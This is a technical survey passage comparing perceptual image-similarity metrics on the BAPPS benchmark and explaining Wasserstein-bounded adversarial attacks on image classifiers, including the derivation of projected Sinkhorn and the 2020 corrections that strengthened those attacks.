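LPIPS with fitted weights beats L2 by 6.6 points, a larger gain than it sounds because the range between guessing and the best possible score is narrow. Guessing scores 50%, and Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) estimated by simulation in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* that a metric that always matched the majority choice would score about 80%. LPIPS therefore covers about two-thirds of that range, while L2 covers less than half.

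Most of the gain over L2 comes from training the network to classify images. An untrained network scores only about a point higher than L2, and fitting the weights adds about another point. The fitted weights help most on traditional distortions, which are the types they were fitted on. On the outputs of real algorithms, they add 0.3 points for AlexNet and 1.5 for VGG. These gains are small enough that it is reasonable to use the unweighted version, as Laidlaw and colleagues do.

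Tuning the whole VGG network brought its score on the traditional and CNN-based distortions together to 81.4%, close to the human 82.6%. But tuning AlexNet the same way lowered its score on real algorithm outputs from 65.0% to 64.3%. A metric can apparently learn the distortions in its training data very well and become slightly worse at judging others.

### Agreement on what is noticeable

For the JND test, Zhang and colleagues published a plot instead of a table of scores, and they give no human ceiling. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (Bhardwaj, Ballé and colleagues, 2020) gives scores for LPIPS. The score measures how well a metric ranks the pairs that people called "the same" ahead of the others when sorting by distance. A perfect ordering scores 100, and a random one would score about 28, because people answered "the same" for 27.9% of the pairs.

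| | Traditional | CNN-based | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-SSIM | 36.2 | 63.8 | 52.5 |
| LPIPS, unweighted | 46.9 | 67.9 | 59.5 |
| LPIPS, fitted weights | 51.9 | 67.8 | 61.5 |
| PIM | 60.1 | 68.5 | 64.4 |

MS-SSIM is a form of SSIM that compares images at several resolutions. Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed PIM, the Perceptual Information Metric, and trained it on pairs of video frames a thirtieth of a second apart, with no human labels or ratings. Their theory was that people mostly perceive what persists from one moment to the next.

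LPIPS is well ahead of MS-SSIM here too, and Zhang and colleagues found that methods with high 2AFC scores tended to have high JND scores (a correlation of 0.928). But PIM leads on traditional distortions, which shows that classifier features are not the best available guide to what people notice, even for ordinary noise and blur. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) reports results competitive with learned metrics on BAPPS from a method that uses no training data.

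### Better classifiers and small shifts

Zhang and colleagues concluded that features that are better at recognizing objects also predict similarity judgments better, which implies that replacing AlexNet with a modern classifier should improve LPIPS. Kumar and colleagues tested this with 722 networks trained on ImageNet and found that it holds only up to a point. The best similarity scores came from networks with 20% to 40% accuracy on small ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-18 with 52.0% accuracy scored 68.5 on BAPPS, while an EfficientNet-B5 with 66.3% accuracy scored 67.2.

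Some very shallow networks whose training stopped early scored 70.2, as high as any network that Zhang and colleagues had trained on human judgments. Kumar and colleagues checked several explanations, including differences in sensitivity to distortion, but the cause remains unclear. The differences are only a few points, so they are weak evidence against any particular network, but they mean that AlexNet's age is not a fault in LPIPS.

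Small shifts are a more practical problem. Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, showed 30 people pairs of 256 by 256 pixel images side by side. People called the images the same in 80.7% of cases when one image had moved by a single pixel, and in 93.3% when the images were identical. They then moved both distorted versions in each BAPPS example by one pixel, leaving the reference alone, and counted how often this changed which version a metric rated closer to the reference. On 64-pixel patches, the result changed in 6.8% of cases for LPIPS, 12.3% for L2 and 13.1% for SSIM.

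LPIPS handles shifts better than SSIM but not as well as people do. PIM's choice changed in only about 2% of cases, possibly because its training data included shifted video frames. Ghildyal and Liu changed how the LPIPS network reduces the resolution of its grids, which roughly halved LPIPS's rate of changed choices, to 3.5%, without reducing its agreement with human choices.

### Ordinary distortions and optimized ones

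The distortions in BAPPS are random draws from a list of operations or side effects of software built for other purposes. None were chosen to fool a network. An attacker limited by LPIPS would instead look for changes that LPIPS underestimates, and such changes may exist even if LPIPS agrees with people on average over random distortions. Even a 64 by 64 colour patch has 12,288 values, so no collection of human judgments could cover all the ways to change it. Ghildyal and Liu's 2023 study found that imperceptible changes can reverse which of two images LPIPS scores as closer to a reference.

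An attack bound applies one threshold to every image, so it also needs distances that are comparable across images. The 2AFC test does not measure this. It compares two distortions of the same patch, so a metric could score well even if its distances were twice as large on textured patches as on smooth ones. The JND score is more relevant because it ranks pairs with different references together, and LPIPS has more room for improvement on it. BAPPS does not provide an LPIPS value below which changes are invisible.

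BAPPS also gives little evidence about whether an LPIPS bound preserves an image's label, because Zhang and colleagues kept the patches small partly to stop people from judging by high-level content.

### DISTS

Two photographs of different parts of the same lawn look much alike, though their individual blades of grass don't match. LPIPS compares activations at matching positions, so it assigns a larger distance to the second photograph than to a badly compressed copy of the first, while people judge the second photograph to be closer. In *Image Quality Assessment: Unifying Structure and Texture Similarity*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) designed Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity (DISTS) to fix this.

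DISTS uses a modified VGG and treats the three colour channels of the image as an extra layer, which makes 1,475 channels in total. For each channel $k$ it calculates the two SSIM factors, $S_1$ from the means and $S_2$ from the variances and covariance, over the whole grid instead of small windows. It then combines them with positive weights that add up to 1:

$$D(x,y) = 1 - \sum_k \left(\alpha_k S_{1,k} + \beta_k S_{2,k}\right)$$

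$S_1$ compares how much of a pattern each image contains, wherever it occurs, so it describes texture, while $S_2$ still depends on position. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights to human quality ratings and also required small distances between patches cut from the same texture. Because DISTS adds the two factors where SSIM multiplies them, the square root of $D$ is a true metric. Including the image itself among the features ensures that only identical images are at distance zero.

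On BAPPS, DISTS scored 68.9%, close to the 69.2% for LPIPS with VGG, although it was not trained on BAPPS. On a set of altered and resampled textures that ten people ranked, its rank correlation with their judgments was 0.91, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS and 0.31 for SSIM. On TID2013, an older collection of quality ratings, DISTS scored 0.83, SSIM 0.73 and LPIPS 0.67, so LPIPS does not beat SSIM on every set of ordinary distortions, as it does on BAPPS. The choice of network may matter, since Zhang and colleagues had found that unweighted AlexNet came close to the best metric they tested on TID2013.

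Tolerance of texture changes helps an attack bound if the aim is to preserve the label, but not if the aim is to keep the change unnoticed. Rearranging the grass in a photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", but someone who saw the two versions one after the other might well notice the difference.

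## Bounding the movement of pixel mass: the first Wasserstein attack, 2019

SSIM and LPIPS compare two images at matching positions, so they treat a moved pattern as a changed one. The Wasserstein distance accounts for how far the pattern has moved, because it treats brightness as material, called pixel mass, that has to travel across the pixel grid.

Wong and colleagues designed an attack on image classifiers that uses the Wasserstein distance to limit how much the image can change. The main difficulty is PGD's projection step, which has no closed-form solution for a Wasserstein ball.

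### Transport plans

Write an image as a list $x$ of $n$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Dividing any image by its total brightness puts it in this form. A transport plan from $x$ to another image $z$ is an $n \times n$ matrix $\Pi$, where $\Pi_{ij}$ is the mass that moves from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$. Moving one unit of mass along that route costs $C_{ij}$. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

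$$d_W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{ij} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi \mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \Pi^\top \mathbf{1} = z$$

The constraint $\Pi\mathbf{1} = x$ means that row $i$ sums to $x_i$, so the plan accounts for all the mass in the original image, including any that stays in place. The constraint $\Pi^\top\mathbf{1} = z$ means that column $j$ sums to $z_j$, so each pixel ends up with the mass it has in $z$. The cost and the constraints are linear in $\Pi$, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

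Wong and colleagues set $C_{ij}$ to the straight-line distance between pixels $i$ and $j$, $\sqrt{(r_i-r_j)^2+(c_i-c_j)^2}$, where $r$ and $c$ are a pixel's row and column. This gives the 1-Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. In a colour image, an attacker can move mass within a channel but not between channels, such as from red to blue.

A row of six pixels has a mass of 1/3 on each of the first three and none on the rest. The table compares three ways to change it.

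| Change | Result | L-infinity | L2 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift everything right by one pixel | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Move the first pixel's mass to the last pixel | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.47 | 1.67 |
| Spread the mass evenly | 1/6 on every pixel | 1/6 | 0.41 | 1.5 |

In a single row, the distance equals the sum of the net mass that has to cross each gap between neighbouring pixels, because no plan can move less than that across any gap. For the shift, 1/3 crosses each of the first three gaps, for a total of 1. For the even spread, the amounts crossing the five gaps are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, for a total of 1.5.

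The shift has twice the L-infinity distance of the even spread but a smaller Wasserstein distance. The shift and the long move have the same Lp distance for every $p$, because each empties one pixel and fills another. Their Wasserstein distances differ because the Wasserstein distance also depends on whether the filled pixel is three places away or five.

The optimal transport plan need not be unique. For the shift, mass times distance totals 1 whether each third of the mass moves one pixel or the first third moves three pixels past the others.

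### What a Wasserstein ball contains

The radius is relative to the image's total mass. A radius of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 5% of it by two. At the same radius, an attacker can therefore move more brightness in a bright image than in a dark one.

The brightening and the checkerboard have identical Lp distances, but Wasserstein distance distinguishes them. Uniform brightening adds mass, so no transport plan can produce it. The checkerboard has a small Wasserstein distance because every pixel that gets darker is next to one that gets lighter. On an image with an average brightness of 0.5, a checkerboard of 8/255 moves 3.1% of the mass by one pixel, so its distance is 0.031. Under SSIM, the brightening is the smaller change.

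The Wasserstein distance handles small shifts of fine detail much better than SSIM. Moving one-pixel stripes of 0.45 and 0.55 sideways gives an SSIM of about −0.69, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.1 because a tenth of the total mass has to move one pixel.

Shifting a handwritten digit by one pixel on a black background produces a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, because moving the centre of mass by one pixel requires moving the mass at least one pixel on average. Wong and colleagues motivate the distance with transformations such as translation and rotation, but on MNIST a Wasserstein ball with a radius below 1 does not contain even a one-pixel translation. In a photograph that fills the frame, the distance for a shift can be much smaller, because similar mass from a neighbouring pixel replaces most of the mass that leaves each pixel.

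### Wasserstein balls around a data distribution

"Wasserstein ball" has another meaning in robustness research. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, put the ball around the probability distribution that the data come from. Their transport plans move probability between whole examples. Moving an image $z_0$ to $z$ has a cost $c(z,z_0)$, typically a squared pixel norm of the difference. This cost does not depend on where in the image the changed pixels are.

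The radius $\rho$ of such a ball limits the average cost over the data. Suppose there are 100 equally likely images, the cost is the squared L2 distance, and $\rho$ is 1. An adversary could change every image by an L2 distance of 1, or change one image by 10 and leave the other 99 alone. A separate bound on each image would not let the adversary change one image more by changing others less.

Finding the worst distribution in the ball is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues replace the fixed radius with a penalty $\gamma$. For each training image, their procedure looks for the altered image that achieves

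$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; z_0) = \sup_z \left\{ \ell(\theta; z) - \gamma\, c(z, z_0) \right\}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, and then updates the network on it. If the loss is smooth enough and $\gamma$ is large enough, this search has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it efficiently. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small radius, so the method suits small to moderate changes. It gives an upper bound on the average loss over every distribution in the ball, but no promise about any particular image.

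Both kinds of ball use the mathematics of transport, but we can infer little about one from a result about the other. Wong and colleagues limit the movement of mass between pixels, separately for each image.

### The projection problem

Each PGD step in the Wasserstein attack adds or subtracts a fixed amount at every pixel, following the sign of the gradient. The result, $w$, is usually outside the ball and may have the wrong total mass. The projection looks for the closest image to $w$ in Euclidean distance that a cheap enough plan can produce from the original $x$:

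$$\min_{z,\; \Pi \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w - z \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi\mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \Pi^\top\mathbf{1} = z, \;\; \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le \varepsilon$$

Unlike in the distance formula, $z$ is unknown here, and the transport cost is limited instead of minimized. The ball is convex, unlike an SSIM ball, because averaging two transport plans also averages their images and their costs. It therefore contains exactly one closest image.

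Finding the exact projection is slow. Even computing just the distance between two lists of $n$ numbers takes general solvers time that grows at least as fast as $n^3 \log n$, according to *Sinkhorn Distances* (Cuturi, 2013). For lists of a few hundred numbers, a single distance could take more than a few seconds. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and PGD needs a new projection at every step for every image.

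### Entropic regularization

Cuturi made transport distances much faster to compute by changing the problem slightly. At least one exact optimal plan uses no more than $2n-1$ of the $n^2$ possible routes. Cuturi added a term that rewards plans with high entropy, $-\sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$, which is larger when a plan spreads its mass over many routes. The best plan is then unique and has the form

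$$\Pi_{ij} = u_i \, e^{-\lambda C_{ij}} \, v_j$$

so $2n$ numbers determine the whole matrix. A method called Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by rescaling the rows so that they add up to $x$, then the columns so that they add up to $z$, and repeating. This takes only multiplications of a matrix and a vector, which graphics processors do quickly. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) later proved that the method approximates transport distances in time nearly proportional to $n^2$, the size of the cost matrix.

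Wong and colleagues add the same entropy term to the projection:

$$\min_{z,\; \Pi} \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - z \rVert_2^2 + \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

The constraints stay the same. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to closeness to $w$ and less to entropy, so the solution is closer to the exact projection.

### Deriving projected Sinkhorn

The derivation uses Lagrange multipliers, which work like prices on the constraints. There is one $\alpha_i$ for the mass leaving each pixel, one $\beta_j$ for the mass arriving at each pixel, and a single $\psi \ge 0$ for the cost of transport. Setting the derivatives with respect to $\Pi$ and $z$ to zero gives

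$$\Pi_{ij} = e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij} - 1}\, e^{\beta_j}, \quad z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda}$$

The plan has the same form as Cuturi's, but $\psi$ takes the place of a fixed constant. The higher $\psi$ is, the less mass travels a long way. Substituting both expressions back gives the dual problem, which is to maximize

$$g(\alpha,\beta,\psi) = -\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\beta\rVert_2^2 - \psi\varepsilon + \alpha^\top x + \beta^\top w - \sum_{ij} e^{\alpha_i}\, e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}\, e^{\beta_j}$$

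For an MNIST digit, the dual has 1,569 unknowns, compared with 614,656 entries in the full transport plan. The dual is also concave, so an algorithm that keeps improving one group of unknowns at a time cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

Projected Sinkhorn repeats three updates. Write $K_{ij} = e^{-\psi C_{ij}-1}$ for the current value of $\psi$.

1. **Update $\alpha$.** Rescale each row so that it adds up to $x_i$. This is the same as the row step in the ordinary Sinkhorn algorithm:
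$$\alpha_i = \log x_i - \log \sum_j K_{ij}\, e^{\beta_j}$$
2. **Update $\beta$.** Choose the new pixel value and rescale the column to match it. With $s_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i} K_{ij}$,
$$\beta_j = \lambda w_j - W\!\left(\lambda\, s_j\, e^{\lambda w_j}\right)$$
3. **Update $\psi$.** Take a Newton step, which uses the first and second derivatives of $g$ to estimate where its maximum is:
$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - t\,\frac{g'}{g''}, \quad g' = \sum_{ij} C_{ij}\Pi_{ij} - \varepsilon, \quad g'' = -\sum_{ij} C_{ij}^2\,\Pi_{ij}$$

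The function $W$ in the $\beta$ update is the Lambert W function, defined by $W(t)\,e^{W(t)} = t$. It appears because setting the derivative of $g$ with respect to $\beta_j$ to zero gives

$$w_j - \frac{\beta_j}{\lambda} = s_j\, e^{\beta_j}$$

The left side is the new pixel value $z_j$, and the right side is the mass that the plan delivers to pixel $j$. Since $\beta_j$ appears both inside and outside an exponential, it can't be isolated with ordinary algebra. Let $q = \lambda s_j e^{\beta_j}$. The equation becomes $\beta_j = \lambda w_j - q$, and substituting this into the definition of $q$ gives $q\,e^q = \lambda s_j e^{\lambda w_j}$, so $q$ is the Lambert W term in the formula.

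In the $\psi$ update, $g'$ is the amount by which the plan exceeds its budget. If the plan is over budget, $g'$ is positive and $g''$ is negative, so $\psi$ rises and long moves shrink the most. The step size $t$ starts at 1, and the algorithm halves it until the new $\psi$ is not negative. It then recomputes the matrix $K$, which stays fixed in the ordinary algorithm.

Once the values converge, the projected image is $z = w - \beta/\lambda$. By the $\beta$ update, this equals the Lambert W term divided by $\lambda$, so no pixel can be negative. A pixel can still exceed full brightness, so the attack clips such values afterwards.

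Algorithm 2 in the paper is the version to implement, because the main text misprints the $\alpha$ update and the formula for pixel distance. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman et al., 2020) also gives the correct $\alpha$ update.

### What the entropy term costs

A two-pixel image shows how the entropy term affects the projection. Let the original be (0.5, 0.5), the image after a gradient step be (0.4, 0.6), and the radius be 0.1. The step moves 0.1 of the mass from one pixel to the other, which is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, so the new image is already in the ball and an exact projection would leave it unchanged.

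With $\lambda = 10$, the entropy-regularized projection returns about (0.439, 0.561) instead. Its plan moves 0.081 to the right and 0.019 to the left. The leftward movement raises the entropy, but it uses part of the budget to cancel some of the rightward movement. With $\lambda = 1000$, the projection returns (0.401, 0.599), which is almost exact.

A transport plan's cost is never less than the true distance, so a converged projection is always inside the ball before clipping. It may be much further inside than necessary, which makes the attack weaker than it could be at its stated radius. Cuturi had seen a similar gap in distances between MNIST digits, where the regularized values stayed about 10% above the exact ones even with little regularization.

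Wong and colleagues used $\lambda = 1000$ on MNIST and 3000 on CIFAR-10. These values regularize real images much more than the two-pixel example suggests. The average pixel of a normalized MNIST digit has a mass of 1/784, or about 0.0013, so squared differences between pixels are around a millionth and remain small even when multiplied by 1000. Raising $\lambda$ further makes the projection more accurate but slower, and eventually causes numerical errors. Wu, Wang and Yu found the approximation too crude for a strong attack and replaced it in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020).

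### Local transport

Even with fewer unknowns, every update uses all $n^2$ entries of $K$. Wong and colleagues therefore allow mass to move only within a 5 by 5 window centred on the pixel where it starts. Routes that leave the window have infinite cost, so their entries in $K$ are zero and the algorithm can skip them.

| Image | Entries in a full plan | Entries with 5 by 5 windows |
|---|---|---|
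| MNIST, 28 by 28, one channel | 614,656 | 19,600 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 by 32, three channels | 3,145,728 | 76,800 |
| ImageNet, 224 by 224, three channels | 7.6 billion | 3.8 million |

The figures for the windows are slight overestimates because pixels near the edge have fewer neighbours. For a window $k$ pixels wide, the work per iteration falls from order $n^2$ to order $nk^2$, so it grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

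Hu and colleagues timed the original attack at 34 minutes for the MNIST test set on one graphics processor. Wu and colleagues counted an average of 80 to 92 Sinkhorn iterations per projection on MNIST and 33 on CIFAR-10, with the original values of $\lambda$. They also note that projected Sinkhorn has no known theoretical convergence rate.

An image made with local transport still satisfies the full Wasserstein bound, because a local plan is a full plan that leaves some routes unused. But the attack can no longer reach every image in the ball. Each projection starts from the original image, so mass never ends up more than two pixels from its starting point in either direction, however many steps PGD takes. In the six-pixel row, this limit allows the one-pixel shift but rules out the even spread at any radius, because the last pixel is three places from the nearest mass.

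### Results

*Wasserstein Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterates*, the documentation for Wong, Schmidt and Kolter's code (2019), summarizes the attack's effect on networks not trained against it. The table gives their accuracy before and during the attack.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, radius 0.1 | MNIST, clean | MNIST, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95% | 3% | 99% | 4% |
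| Certified for L-infinity | 66% | 61% | 98% | 48% |
| Binarized input | – | – | 99% | 14% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard network's accuracy was 94.7% before the attack. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on half of the images at a radius of 0.5, which is too small to shift a digit by one pixel. Wu and colleagues later ran the attack against the same MNIST network with the same $\lambda$ and measured an accuracy of 96.5% at a radius of 0.1, 78.0% at 0.3 and 40.1% at 0.5. Their accuracy at 0.5 is about 10 points lower than the original result, perhaps because they tuned the step size.

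The fall to 3% shows that the method works but is not strong evidence of a new weakness in ordinary classifiers. On a CIFAR-10 image with an average brightness of 0.5, a radius of 0.1 allows a checkerboard perturbation that changes each pixel value by up to 0.1. That is about three times the usual L-infinity bound, at which ordinary networks already fail.

The binarized network rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the digit, which removes any small change to a pixel that was nearly black or nearly white. This makes it a simple defence against an L-infinity attack. But a Wasserstein attack can concentrate mass on a few pixels and push them across the rounding threshold, and the attack reduced this network's accuracy to 14%.

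Wong and colleagues also observed that their perturbations follow the image's content. On an image of a 6, the Wasserstein attack left the empty background unchanged, while an L-infinity attack altered pixels everywhere. For digits, this follows partly from the method. Black pixels have no mass to move, and under local transport they can receive mass only from within two pixels, so most of the background has to stay black. For photographs, Wu and colleagues attribute the shapes visible in the perturbations to heavy entropic regularization, since their own more exact attacks tended to move only a few pixels.

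The CIFAR-10 network certified for L-infinity is the hardest case to interpret. Its accuracy fell 5 points under the attack, from 66% to 61%, while the standard network lost about 92 points. Its training may also protect it against small movements of mass, since many of them change each pixel only slightly. However, its certificate covers only an L-infinity ball, and the Wasserstein ball contains many images outside that, so 61% is only an upper limit on its accuracy over the Wasserstein ball. Its true accuracy there may be well below that, because Hu and colleagues found that the attack often used less than half of its allowed radius.

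## Corrected and stronger Wasserstein attacks, 2020

In 2020 two groups found that Wong and colleagues' 2019 attack was much weaker than its stated radius suggested. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, also found mistakes in how the 2019 work defined and enforced the Wasserstein ball. They kept projected Sinkhorn but added a missing constraint and changed the gradient step. Wu and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, replaced the approximate projection with an exact one and added a faster attack that needs no projection.

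### Dimmed images at distance zero

The 2019 distance compares two images after dividing each by its total brightness, so it ignores differences in overall brightness. For example, the distance between a handwritten digit and a copy of it at a thirtieth of the brightness is zero.

Without using gradients or search, Hu and colleagues divided the pixel values of every MNIST test image by 30. The network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks then misclassified 86% of the test set.

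The dimmed digits are nearly black. No pixel can be brighter than 1/30 of full brightness, or 8.5 on a scale of 0 to 255, and a person might have trouble reading them. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network makes mistakes people would not make. But it is a serious problem for the definition, because a ball of any radius, even zero, contains these images.

The 2019 attack did not use this loophole, because it multiplied each projected image by the original's total brightness, which kept the total the same. The written threat model had omitted a condition that the attack already met.

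### Clamping can leave the ball

The 2019 attack also clamped any pixel value above 1 back to 1 after each projection, as attacks under Lp norms do. Clamping keeps the image inside an Lp ball because the original value lies between 0 and 1, so the clamped value is closer to it. Under the Wasserstein distance, clamping can move the image further from the original because it removes mass.

For example, take a row of six pixels with values (1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5) and a total mass of 2. Moving 0.2 from the second pixel to the first gives (1.2, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), at a distance of 0.1 as a fraction of the total mass. Clamping the first pixel to 1 then gives (1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), with a total of 1.8. The last pixel now holds 27.8% of the mass instead of 25%, and the extra 2.8% would have to cross the empty pixels in the middle. After both images are normalized, the distance from the original is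 0.167, which exceeds an attack radius of 0.1 by two-thirds.

The 2019 attack rarely left the ball this way because it often used less than half of the radius. When Hu and colleagues strengthened the attack but kept the old projection and the clamping, the images exceeded the radius by 50% on average and by more than 200% in some cases. Without a fix, a stronger attack would have succeeded partly by using images outside the threat model.

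Their constrained Wasserstein ball adds both missing conditions:

$$\mathcal{B}(x,\varepsilon) = \{x' : d_W(x,x') \le \varepsilon,\;\; \lVert x' \rVert_1 = \lVert x \rVert_1,\;\; 0 \le x'_j \le 1 \text{ for every } j\}$$

Here $d_W$ still compares the normalized images. The condition on the L1 norm, the total brightness of an image, rules out dimming, and the limits on pixel values rule out images that would need clamping.

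The definition may still have a gap for colour images. It normalizes the red, green and blue channels separately and adds their three distances, but it requires only the total brightness of the whole image to stay the same. An attacker could scale the red channel down and the blue channel up, keeping the same total, and all three distances would be zero. The algorithm does not exploit this gap, because it moves mass only within a channel.

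### Adding the limit to projected Sinkhorn

To avoid clamping, the projection has to know about the brightness limit while it searches. In a normalized image, full brightness corresponds to $r = 1/\lVert x \rVert_1$, where $x$ is the original before normalization. Hu and colleagues add the constraint $z_j \le r$ for every pixel of the projected image $z$. This brings in one more dual variable per pixel, $\varphi_j \ge 0$, which works as a price on exceeding the limit. With $w$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ as in projected Sinkhorn, the solution satisfies

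$$z_j = w_j - \frac{\beta_j + \varphi_j}{\lambda}, \quad \varphi_j = \max\left(0,\; \lambda(w_j - r) - \beta_j\right)$$

In practice the algorithm can update $\beta_j$ and $\varphi_j$ together:

1. Make the old $\beta_j$ update, ignoring the limit.
2. If the new pixel value is at most $r$, keep it and set $\varphi_j$ to zero.
3. Otherwise set the pixel to exactly $r$, and rescale column $j$ of the transport plan to deliver that amount. With $s_j = \sum_i e^{\alpha_i} K_{ij}$ as before, this means $\beta_j = \log r - \log s_j$.

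The next row update restores the mass leaving each pixel, so mass that no longer fits on a full pixel goes to other destinations or stays where it was.

The extra constraint slows convergence, so attacking the MNIST test set took 78 minutes instead of 34. Hu and colleagues reduced this to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the dual variables of the previous PGD step. They also made the stopping rule stricter, so that the projection ends only when the plan's cost is at most 1% over the radius and the output's total mass is within 0.01 of 1.

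The corrected projection alone makes the attack slightly weaker. On an undefended MNIST network, it raised the average radius needed to change a digit's label from 0.443 to 0.460. This increase is expected because the correction leaves the attacker fewer options.

### Larger steps in a better direction

The improvement in strength came from the gradient step. The 2019 attack used only the sign of the gradient. Hu and colleagues used the direction of steepest ascent under the L2 norm, which is the gradient itself. With $g$ for the gradient, the step is

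$$\alpha\,\frac{g}{\max_j |g_j|}$$

If three pixels have gradient entries 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1, the sign step changes them by $\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. The L2 step changes them by $\alpha$, $0.11\alpha$ and $-0.11\alpha$. The difference probably matters more under a Wasserstein bound than under an L-infinity bound. An L-infinity bound lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount, but a Wasserstein bound sets a single limit for the whole image, so the attacker does better to concentrate changes on the pixels that affect the loss most.

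They also set $\alpha$ to 0.06 in the normalized image, much larger than the original step, so one step can change a single pixel by up to 6% of the image's total mass. For small radii $\varepsilon$ they reduced $\alpha$ to $\varepsilon/2$, because a large step would only make the projection converge more slowly.

The table separates the effects of these changes on the robust accuracy, in percent, of the CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained against their own attack. Each radius is the Wasserstein radius multiplied by the number of pixels in an image.

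| Attack | 5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 attack | 82 | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 | 80 |
| With larger steps | 81 | 78 | 70 | 55 | 23 | 1 |
| With larger steps and the L2 direction | 76 | 58 | 35 | 20 | 9 | 1 |

At a scaled radius of 100, accuracy fell from 82% to 20%. The larger steps account for 27 points of the drop and the L2 direction for 35. On the defended MNIST network at the same scaled radius, accuracy was 94% under the 2019 attack, 88% with larger steps, and 39% with both changes.

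On the undefended MNIST network, the average radius needed to change a label fell to 0.135, this time without multiplying by the pixel count. Hu and colleagues also found that, in the same unit, rotating a digit by 5 degrees moves it an average distance of 0.5, and a Gaussian blur three pixels wide moves it 0.3. So the attack usually succeeds inside a ball too small to contain even a slight rotation. This weakens the original case for the Wasserstein ball, which was that it covers natural transformations that pixel norms exclude. The ball does cover them at large radii, but the classifiers already fail there for other reasons.

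### Testing the projection by itself

Wu and colleagues tested the projection instead. They normalized two random lists of 400 numbers and treated them as 20 by 20 pixel images. The Wasserstein distance between the images was 0.797. They then projected the second image onto balls around the first and used an exact linear-programming solver to measure how far each result was from the centre.

For a ball of radius 0.5, the correct projection lies on the boundary, at a distance of 0.500. A ball of radius 1.0 already contains the second image, so the correct projection leaves it at 0.797.

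| Projection | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.500 | 0.797 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, strong regularization | 0.267 | 0.356 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, medium | 0.402 | 0.498 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, weak | 0.437 | 0.555 |

Projected Sinkhorn's most accurate result was 0.437, while the correct value was 0.500. It needed 205 iterations to reach that result, compared with 28 for its least accurate one, and it failed numerically with weaker regularization. Both methods that Wu and colleagues propose gave 0.500 and 0.797.

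The error is larger in the second column, where the image should stay unchanged and only the entropy term alters it. In a uniform image of 784 pixels, for example, spreading each pixel's mass evenly over 25 destinations would raise the entropy by $\log 25$, about 3.2, which changes the objective by 0.0032 at the original MNIST setting of $\lambda = 1000$. Half the squared L2 length of the normalized image is only 0.0006. The projection therefore sacrifices a lot of accuracy for more entropy whenever the radius allows it.

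This also explains why the old attack needed large steps. After a small step the image is still near the original, where the entropy term dominates, so the projection pulls it back towards the centre of the ball. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, projected Sinkhorn with steps of 0.01 or smaller barely reduced a classifier's accuracy. Steps of 0.1 and 1.0 reduced it, but erratically. The larger steps that Hu and colleagues chose by experiment probably help for the same reason.

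### Searching over transport plans

An image alone does not reveal whether it is inside a Wasserstein ball. Wu (2020), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, a master's thesis that extends the paper, notes that even checking this requires solving a large linear program. Checking a transport plan is simple, because its cost is just a sum. Wu and colleagues therefore make the plan $\Pi$ the thing that the attack optimizes:

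$$\max_{\Pi \ge 0}\; L(\theta,\, \Pi^\top\mathbf{1},\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi\mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le \delta$$

The adversarial image is $\Pi^\top\mathbf{1}$, the column sums of $\Pi$. This is the same problem as before in different variables, because every image in the ball has a plan that produces it within the budget.

Here $x$ keeps its ordinary pixel values, and the budget is $\delta = \varepsilon \sum_i x_i$, so the radius $\varepsilon$ expresses the budget as a fraction of the image's total mass.

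PGD works on the plan much as it does on an image. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Pi_{ij}$ equals its gradient with respect to pixel $j$, because adding mass to a pixel has the same effect wherever the mass came from. The attack adds a multiple of this gradient to $\Pi$, which gives a matrix $G$. It then has to find the closest allowed plan to $G$:

$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{ij}(\Pi_{ij} - G_{ij})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pi\mathbf{1} = x, \;\; \sum_{ij}\Pi_{ij}C_{ij} \le \delta$$

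### Exact projection by bisection

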